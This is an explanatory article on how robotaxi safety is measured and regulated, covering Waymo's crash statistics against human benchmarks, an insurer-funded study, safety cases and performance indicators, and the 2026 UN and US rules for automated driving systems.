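Waymo's human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the results do not show that its cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo's cars are also newer than average, but this seems to explain little of the difference. Waymo reports that in a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering about 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

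### Human crashes that nobody reports

Drivers often settle minor collisions without calling the police, but until June 2025 robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact. Comparing the reported crash rates directly would therefore make robotaxis look worse relative to human drivers than they are. Waymo cites an NHTSA estimate that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to police. To correct for this, it divides the police-reported rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it from 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles.

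Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%, down from 82%. The true figure for Waymo's cities could be higher or lower, because the 32% is a national estimate and reporting habits vary. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or air bag deployments. Some of those human crashes also go unreported, so Waymo's advantage in these categories would be slightly larger than it appears.

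Crashes that cause only property damage are much harder to compare. Waymo states on one part of its website that 60% of these crashes go unreported among human drivers, and on another that almost 70% do. Correcting for this means dividing the reported crash rate by 0.4 or by roughly 0.3, and the second choice makes the human benchmark about a third higher.

### An analysis by insurers' researchers

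In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for underreporting by removing robotaxi crashes that a person would not have reported, rather than adding missing human crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, paid for the study, a preprint that had not yet completed peer review.

The researchers started with 1,692 reports filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that were not on public roads, were not crashes or did not involve a vehicle under automated control, which left 736, apart from two they could not judge. They read each description and decided whether a reasonable person would have called the police. If no two of the three researchers agreed, they discussed the case. They judged 159 crashes to be definitely or possibly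 reportable, 64 of them involving a Waymo car with no human driver.

These 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Seven Waymo crashes had unknown injury severity. If all crashes of unknown severity, for both Waymo and human drivers, are counted as injury crashes, the reduction in injury crashes is about 75%.

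The result depends heavily on the screening. Of the 736 crashes, 372 were driverless Waymo crashes, and counting them all would have put Waymo's rate 83% above the human one. Waymo's rate would match the human rate if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 crashes they screened out. Police involvement appeared in 16% of the crashes they dismissed and 68% of those they considered clearly reportable, which suggests that their judgement was sound.

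The choice of benchmark had an even larger effect in San Francisco. Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo's correction for underreporting explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from location, because the IIHS benchmark includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, and Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's own rate in the city up to June 2026 was 0.67, which is 90% below its benchmark and still 47% below the much less favourable IIHS benchmark. The 47% is probably too low, because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that a person might not have reported.

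Smaller categories contain too few crashes to show much. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but this was based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, based on three crashes, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. There were no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have been involved in only about 1.1 over the same distance, so a fleet as safe as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

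About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which reduces injuries because nobody inside can be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates this effect using more serious driverless crashes from several companies. Someone was hurt in 14% of the crashes with an empty car and 44% of those with an occupied one, compared with 66% for human drivers. Empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in severity. Waymo points out that its air bags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which air bags deployed fell by about as much as injuries did. This suggests that empty cars are not the main reason for Waymo's lower injury rate.

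Avoiding injuries because a car is empty is still a real benefit, unless robotaxis add a lot of traffic. At Waymo's current injury-crash rate, the total number of injury crashes would rise only if its cars drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

Teoh and colleagues are more independent than Waymo's own researchers, but not completely independent. They used Waymo's mileage figures, and two of them had written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff. Their data end in December 2024. Waymo has driven more than four times as far since then, and nobody outside the company has examined those miles in comparable detail.

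### Tesla, Zoox and Chinese operators

No similar calculation is possible for Waymo's competitors, because US companies must report crashes but not mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Zoox, for example, had ten crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered reportable. If it had driven 2.5 million miles, its crash rate would about equal the human rate. At 10 million miles it would be about a quarter of the human rate, and at 1 million about two and a half times the human rate.

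Tesla and Zoox both claim their technology is safer than human drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. To support this claim for a robotaxi service, a company would need to publish miles driven without a supervisor, by city and month. Miles that Tesla owners drive with driver assistance could not replace these, because the owners can correct the system's errors.

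Chinese operators are even harder to assess because NHTSA's reports cover only US roads. A comparison would need crash reports and driverless mileage from the companies, not just a large total of kilometres driven, as well as a human benchmark for the same Chinese cities.

Raw crash counts can be badly misleading. The Los Angeles Times reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling.

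Jang compares the mix of crashes instead of their frequency, so the analysis doesn't need mileage. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes were similarly underrepresented among driverless crashes. In serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind.

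This method can include every company that files reports, but it cannot show whether any of them is safe, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix of crash types. Waymo accounted for 79% of the driverless crashes in the comparison, so the results are weak evidence about other companies. Jang used a language model to classify the crashes from the companies' descriptions, and it identified the type correctly in 74% of the cases that could be checked. It recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the automated car struck the other vehicle, apparently because it followed the company's wording. Jang therefore used NHTSA's structured data to decide which car had struck the other.

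### A safer average with one dangerous behaviour

Suppose human drivers and a robotaxi fleet each drive 100 million miles on the same roads, with these numbers of injury crashes:

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| At intersections | 160 | 10 |
| Front-to-rear | 70 | 35 |
| Driving into roadworks | 2 | 6 |
| All others | 168 | 29 |
| Total | 400 | 80 |

The robotaxis have 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, but three times as many at roadworks. Bringing the roadworks figure down to the human level would raise the overall reduction only from 80% to 81%. Chance could easily change the total number of crashes by 15 or 20, so nobody would notice the defect or its repair from the overall rate.

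Looking at each type of crash separately helps, but it can produce false alarms. If the robotaxis were no worse than people at roadworks, they would still have a 1.7% chance of six or more crashes there. An analyst who checked 20 types of crash, each with the same chance of a misleading result, would find at least one apparent defect 28% of the time. Looking for the behaviour itself, driving into roadworks, is much quicker, because most entries injure nobody and a company could investigate after the first.

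Waymo's cars were repeatedly passing stopped school buses in December 2025, when the company claimed 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, NPR reported. Both could be true because none of the known school-bus violations had injured anyone, so none appeared in the injury statistics.

From a public health perspective, the total matters most, and replacing the robotaxis in the example with human drivers would lead to 320 more injury crashes. But the people who benefit from the lower total are mostly other road users, while road workers face three times the risk and have no say in it. As with the school buses, a low average doesn't justify leaving a known defect in place.

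The two perspectives conflict only while the company is working on the repair. Suppose it keeps its cars off a set of roads that includes all the roadworks and accounts for 5% of its miles, and human drivers cover those miles instead. The human drivers would have about 22 injury crashes there, compared with about 10 for the robotaxis. The restriction would protect road workers but lead to about 12 more injury crashes overall, and that number would grow with every month the repair took. A regulator might still choose it, because the defect could be worse than it appears from the early figures or because the workers never accepted the extra risk.

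The balance could be quite different on freeways, where both the human crash rate and the consequences of an error differ from those on city streets. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) gives human crash rates for freeways, but Waymo has not published a comparable rate for its own cars, so nobody outside the company can yet do this calculation for California's freeway ban.

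## Safety cases and independent assessment

Crash statistics arrive too late to decide whether new software should go on the road, and no single test is enough. Developers therefore have to combine many incomplete kinds of evidence, and they use a safety case to explain how the evidence fits together. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a method from the University of York, uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

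*The Open Safety Case Framework* (2024) describes a safety case as a set of claims about safety, the evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two. Engineers divide each claim into subclaims until evidence can support each one directly. Test results alone are not a safety case, because they don't explain why passing those tests would show that the car is safe.

### A safety case for avoiding closed lanes

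Suppose a robotaxi company claims that "the vehicle avoids closed lanes". This is too vague to disprove, so its engineers specify that on freeways, the cars enter no more than one in 10,000 of the closed lanes they encounter. If the fleet encounters 400 of these closures a week, this limit allows about one entry every 25 weeks. The company would also have to justify the limit, which depends on how often people are working in the closed lanes.

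| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption | What to measure in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's map shows planned closures | Comparison of the map with road agencies' notices | Agencies give accurate notice | Share of closures missing from the map |
| The car recognises an unmapped closure at least 160 metres ahead | Replayed recordings, simulation and track tests with varied cones and signs | The tests resemble the closures that crews really set up | Late recognitions per week |
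| The car does not cross a recognised closure to avoid another hazard | Simulated emergencies beside closures | The simulated hazards resemble real ones | Planned paths that cross a recognised closure |
| A car that enters anyway notices, slows down and leaves safely | Track tests and drills with remote staff | The car has a connection and staff are free | Time from entry to the first correct response |

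The 160-metre figure comes from the braking formula. At 65 mph, a car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 155 metres to stop.

Hawkins and colleagues divide their top-level claim into two, covering the system inside and outside its intended operating conditions, or operational design domain (ODD). The division is useful because a closed lane is presumably outside the ODD. A developer who argued only about driving within the ODD might never study what a car does once it is among road workers.

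The York method also marks the points in a safety case where the developer must separately argue that an item is trustworthy. For closed lanes, one such item is the list of cone and sign arrangements used in the tests. The developer would have to explain who compiled the list, what sources they used, and why it is unlikely to omit a common arrangement.

### Indicators that reopen the argument

A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to a claim, with a threshold that shows the claim to be false. For the overall claim about closed lanes, the threshold could be two entries within four weeks. The fleet would meet 1,600 closures in that time, so if the claim is true, the expected number of entries is 0.16. The chance of two or more is

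1 − e^(−0.16) × (1 + 0.16) ≈ 1.2%

A breach would therefore be good evidence that the claim is wrong. Over a year of four-week periods, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 14%, which a company could probably tolerate. However, the indicator is slow to detect a wrong claim. Even if the true entry rate were ten times the claimed one, the chance of a breach in any four-week period would be only 48%.

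Late recognitions can give an earlier warning because they are more common than entries into closed lanes. Suppose the company claims that its cars recognise 99.9% of closures in time, and sets the threshold at three late recognitions in a week. If the claim is true, the chance that the cars reach the threshold in a given week is 0.8%. If they start to recognise 1% of closures too late, the chance rises to 76%, and they may reach the threshold before any car has entered a closed lane.

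However, this indicator of late recognition misses closures that a car never recognises, because the car's logs show those lanes as ordinary. The company therefore also has to compare the cars' routes with road agencies' records and follow up complaints from road crews.

After a breach, the developer has to treat the claim as false, restrict the cars accordingly, and find out why the original evidence was misleading. It can then correct the software or narrow the claim. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder to explain away the first few failures. Under a two-entry rule covering every city, Waymo would have taken its cars off all freeways on 19 April 2026, when entries in Phoenix reached six. That would probably have prevented the seven Bay Area entries a month later, unless engineers had wrongly concluded in the meantime that the problem was solved.

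### Why a second check may add little

Multiplying the error rates of several checks against the same danger gives their combined error rate only if the errors are independent. Suppose the map misses 10% of road closures and the perception software misses 10%. If the misses are independent, the two checks together miss 10% × 10% = 1% of closures. If they miss the same closures, together they still miss 10%.

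For two checks that each miss a share *p*, the general formula is

P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.3 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 3.7%. Some correlation is likely for closed lanes. A crew that closes a lane in a hurry after a crash may have no time to notify the road agency and may put out only a few cones, so the closure is both missing from the map and hard to recognise.

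Adding checks does not solve the problem if some closures defeat all of them. In the table, each check is assumed to miss 10% of closures. In the third column, 5% of closures defeat every check, perhaps because the only sign of each is a parked truck. The remaining misses in that column are independent.

| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, if 5% of closures defeat every check | All miss, if they miss the same closures |
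|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

Engineers can measure the overlap by running two checks on the same 1,000 closures. Each would miss about 100, and if the checks are independent, they should both miss about 10 of the same closures. If they both miss the same 50, a third, similar check is probably a waste of money, and the company should study those 50 closures instead. Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to look for common causes of failure throughout the design process and to write safety requirements that address them.

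The same reasoning applies to the evidence in a safety case. If one team writes the list of closures to test in the simulator, on the test track and in the supervised drives, good results in all three are little stronger evidence than a good result in one.

### What UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 require

UL 4600 and ISO 5083 give developers detailed advice on what to include in a safety case. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) argue in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* that the older standards for malfunctions and inadequate designs are not enough at Levels 3 to 5, and that these two documents fill the gap.

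UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. It covers the vehicle, the infrastructure it depends on and the developer's own processes, including its safety culture and testing tools. It sets no pass mark, such as a maximum crash rate. For closed lanes, for example, a developer would have to consider whether the road agencies' notices are reliable, whether the simulator is good enough, and whether an engineer who doubts the results can safely say so.

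ISO/TS 5083 is an international technical specification that focuses on how to design, verify and validate an ADS. According to Mudunuri and colleagues, it treats the safety case as proof of acceptable safety for a particular feature in a particular environment. It calls for risk criteria, several layers of verification, and monitoring after deployment, and it also covers cybersecurity. The limit of one entry in 10,000 closures is an example of a risk criterion.

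The two documents work well together because a safety case needs both a clear argument and good tests, and having one does not guarantee the other. Compliance with either document is generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules, known as WP.29, adopted Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. The two share most of their technical content and apply to systems at Level 3 and above. Regulation No. 185 covers vehicles including cars, buses and lorries (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

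In GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria.

A safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find and control risks throughout the life of the ADS, from development to use on the road. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft GTR, notes that the draft requires periodic independent audits, both internal and external. An auditor might examine who can order the cars off the freeway, and whether that person also has to meet a revenue target. Such a system should catch changes like Uber's decision to put one person in each test car instead of two, because someone would have to assess the risk first.

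The Global Technical Regulation (GTR) requires simulation, track and road tests. A late amendment, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, also requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of every simulation toolchain. Authorities can demand demonstrations or further tests. Manufacturers then use the results in a safety case to show that the remaining risk is not "unreasonable". After sale, they continue to monitor the vehicles and report occurrences.

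The draft that Sidley describes sets broad requirements for driving. The ADS must not cause a collision, must detect and respond to relevant objects and events, and, if a collision is unavoidable, "shall aim to mitigate its severity". The draft sets no maximum stopping distance or crash rate. This makes the rules flexible enough for new technology, but leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement.

### The competent and careful driver

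The rules also require an ADS to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. This is a higher standard than the average driver in crash statistics, which include people who were drunk or looking at a phone. It is also less precise, because nobody has a crash rate for drivers who are always competent and careful.

In May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed guidance that would have manufacturers explain how they apply the standard, taking account of national differences. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the proposal would allow manufacturers to compare the ADS with a model of a reference driver, or to compare the car's behaviour with what a careful driver would do.

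The choice of approach could decide whether a car passes. Waymo defended its car in the Santa Monica collision by arguing that an attentive human would have hit the child harder, which is close to the reference-driver approach. An assessor who looked at behaviour could instead ask whether a careful driver would have been going that fast outside a school. Manufacturers should probably have to use both approaches for situations like this one.

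### From adoption to national law

electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) points out that the UN vote did not approve any driverless vehicle for public roads. It produced rules that countries can use when they issue approvals. There are two texts because countries have different systems for checking vehicles.

The European Union and Japan use type approval, so an authority must certify a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards, mainly through tests, investigations and recalls.

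Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's type approvals. GTR No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a GTR as a non-binding template that each country decides whether and how to use.

| Rules | Who checks the vehicle | Status in late November 2026 |
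|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | A type-approval authority, before sale | Not yet in force |
| GTR No. 26 | Depends on national law | Adopted, but binding only where a country puts it into its own law |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A type-approval authority, before sale | In force |
| US federal safety standards | The manufacturer, with later checks by NHTSA | No standard for how well an ADS drives |

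A formal notice by the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force around 30 January 2027, and even then a country can decline to apply it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that the new rules were expected to enter into force sooner, about a month after the vote.

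The EU has a type-approval law for driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Germany's approval authority, the KBA, requires a certificate for the manufacturer's safety management system before it considers an application, according to its *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*.

Other countries will take different routes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China told the working group that it was preparing national rules based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions. Australia belongs to the 1958 agreement but does not issue type approvals.

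Mutual recognition saves manufacturers from repeating the same assessment in every country, but a bad assessment can then affect every country that accepts it. Switzerland asked whether the requirements for an authority's expertise would also apply to countries that only accept an approval, and the United Kingdom replied that only the authority granting the approval has to meet them. A country with few ADS specialists can therefore benefit from another's expertise, but it may be unable to tell whether the assessment was thorough.

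### US proposals

The United States voted for the GTR, but the vote did not change US law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of a GTR, and must notify the forum in writing if it decides it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly will not copy the text into its regulations.

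A federal safety standard has to be objective. A standard could require a car to stop for a particular arrangement of cones from 65 mph, and any laboratory could check the result. A requirement for a convincing safety case could cover far more situations, but two competent assessors might disagree about whether a case is convincing. The objective test also has a weakness, because a developer could tune the software to that arrangement and the car could still fail to stop for others.

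NHTSA announced on 10 March 2026 that it was starting work on performance requirements for automated driving systems, which it expects to become one or more federal standards. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), published on 31 July, lists this work among the activities under its AV Framework, a policy launched in April 2025. The policy's aims are safe operation on public roads, fewer unnecessary regulatory barriers, and commercial deployment.

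The framework also changes how NHTSA grants exemptions to vehicles that do not meet existing standards, for example because they have no manual controls. NHTSA used to set fixed conditions for the vehicle's whole life, if it set any. It can now issue an "operational authorisation" that fits the system's current abilities and change the terms later. A company might start with a small, slow service and get permission to run a larger or faster one as its software improves.

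This gives NHTSA a power similar to California's control over the ODD, but only for vehicles that need an exemption. A robotaxi with ordinary controls that meets the existing standards does not need one. Between March and June 2026, NHTSA also proposed changing the standards for gear displays, windscreen wipers, defogging, tyre labels and brakes to suit vehicles without manual controls. The changes are sensible because some existing requirements, such as those for keeping the windscreen clear, mainly serve a human driver. But as more of these vehicles comply with the standards, fewer companies will need an exemption, and NHTSA will have fewer opportunities to set operating conditions.

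Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) in February 2026. According to Sidley, it would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over ADS and aim to replace differing state rules with a clearer federal framework. There is no sign that the bill had become law by late November. If Congress overrides state rules, the fate of California's permits will matter a great deal, because they require a safety case and let the state restrict where a fleet may drive.

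NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, safety management systems and work zones. It told the UN working group in October that it would accept comments until 31 July 2027 and might extend the deadline, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### How assessors examine a safety case

Wagner (2026) observes in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* that researchers have put considerable effort into constructing safety cases but much less into how to evaluate them. Wagner proposes a three-stage method that includes comparing a safety case's argument with safety cases other experts have already reviewed, such as the Open Autonomy Safety Case, and then judging the quality of the evidence.

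In the closed-lane example, the comparison might show that the developer left out a claim about temporary signs that the reference case includes. When judging the evidence, the assessor might find that all the track tests used new, evenly spaced orange cones in daylight. Wagner applied the method to safety cases from several developers while they were still working on their vehicles, when a gap is much cheaper to correct. The main limitation is that an assessor who relies on the comparison can miss a danger that the reference case also omits. The method also needs to be tested against results on the road, to see whether developers with better-rated cases later have fewer failures.

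The York method helps developers build a case, but assessors can also use it as a guide to what they should examine. Its eight stages run from defining the operating conditions to verifying the finished system, and version 1.1, published in July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage. Hawkins and colleagues are clear about its limits:

- it covers work before deployment, although the case should consider later stages
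- it deals with one autonomous system at a time and does not explicitly cover several that work together
- it assumes that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe"

These limits are serious for robotaxis. In the San Francisco power outage, hundreds of cars needed help at once, and a safety case about one car could have been sound without covering that situation. Much of the disagreement is also about what counts as "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues note that people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from a comparable conventional one, so comparing the two directly may not settle whether the autonomous system is safe enough.

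In September 2026, the United Kingdom found that some requirements in UN Regulation No. 185 had no matching assessment instructions, and that some instructions matched no requirement. The United Kingdom asked whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The accompanying guidance was still a draft in the spring and was due to be restructured before a September meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). A workshop on applying the rules first met on 15 October, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that at least two rounds of amendments are planned. Early assessments may therefore differ considerably between countries.

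Software updates make assessment harder still, because an approval that took a year could be partly out of date six weeks later. The Netherlands has proposed that authorities check how a company manages its AI, including how it collects data and controls changes, instead of approving each updated model again. This would be practical if the company's controls were good. But a routine update made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses, so authorities should at least reassess updates that affect a safety claim the cars have recently breached.

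### Arguing towards a chosen conclusion

A company that has spent billions on a robotaxi will want its safety case to conclude that the robotaxi is safe, and it chooses the claims, the tests and the wording. The consultancy NCC Group's *Goal based regulation* warns that broad goals such as "safer than a human driver" encourage companies to pick favourable data and declare success. The paper recommends that companies break such goals down into arguments and evidence that cover vulnerable people and rare catastrophes.

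A rough calculation shows the extent of the problem. Suppose half of the systems that companies want to deploy are safe enough. If skilled writers can produce a persuasive case for 95% of the safe systems and 80% of the unsafe ones, the chance that a system with a persuasive case is safe is

0.95/(0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

A safety case hardly changes the odds that a system is safe if the assessor accepts safe and unsafe systems at nearly the same rate. If half of the systems submitted are safe, an assessor who accepts 90% of the safe ones and only 30% of the unsafe ones would raise the chance that an accepted system is safe from 50% to 75%. The value of a safety case therefore depends mostly on how well someone can tell a good one from a bad one.

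Outside assessors are a partial answer because they have less to gain from a favourable result, though a company that pays its assessor may choose a lenient one. Assessors also need access to raw data and time to examine it. Access can be a problem when different companies make the car and the ADS. A British paper on approving the ADS separately from the car lists withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the possible difficulties.

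The loss of a British military aircraft shows how assessment can fail. In September 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, and an outside company had acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the case had missed the fire hazard. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

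A better safeguard is to make the developer look for counter-evidence. For each claim, it would list what could make the claim false and show how it had checked. An assessor could also pay a separate team to design road closures that fool the car. If the team fails after a month of trying, that is much more persuasive than another thousand tests designed by the developer, although the team, like the developer, may not think of every closure that could fool the car.

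Indicators from the field are the hardest evidence to dismiss, if the company sets the thresholds before deployment and someone outside the company can see the results. Otherwise, the company could redefine what counts as a late recognition or raise the limit after a breach. Field evidence is also available only after the public has been exposed to the danger. It works best for errors that often occur in harmless forms, and poorly for a rare error that kills someone the first time it occurs.

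### Whether safety cases reduce harm

No good direct evidence shows that safety cases reduce crashes or injuries involving self-driving vehicles. A low crash rate at a company with a safety case is weak evidence that the case helped, because a careful company would probably write a good case and also have fewer crashes without one. Developers rarely publish their cases in full, so outsiders cannot check whether a case covered a failure that later occurred.

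Crash reporting has a better documented record than safety cases. NHTSA states that following up on crash reports contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. These figures link the reports to particular corrections, though they do not show how many injuries the recalls prevented. No regulator has published a similar count of dangerous designs that a safety case stopped before deployment.

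The Nimrod review provides some indirect evidence that safety cases can prevent accidents. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the loss of the aircraft. That is plausible, because investigators traced the fire to design features that engineers could have examined beforehand. But he was judging one aircraft in hindsight, and learned driving software is much harder to examine than fuel pipes.

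A proper test of whether assessments predict safety would have assessors grade safety cases before deployment, then compare the grades with later violations, recalls and crashes per mile. A clear result would be hard to get soon, because only six companies held California permits for driverless testing when the State Assembly counted them. With so few, the ranking by grade would have to match the ranking by later safety almost perfectly to rule out chance. Assessors could learn more by grading individual claims and checking whether the ones they rated weak are the ones that fail on the road, since each company's case contains hundreds of claims.
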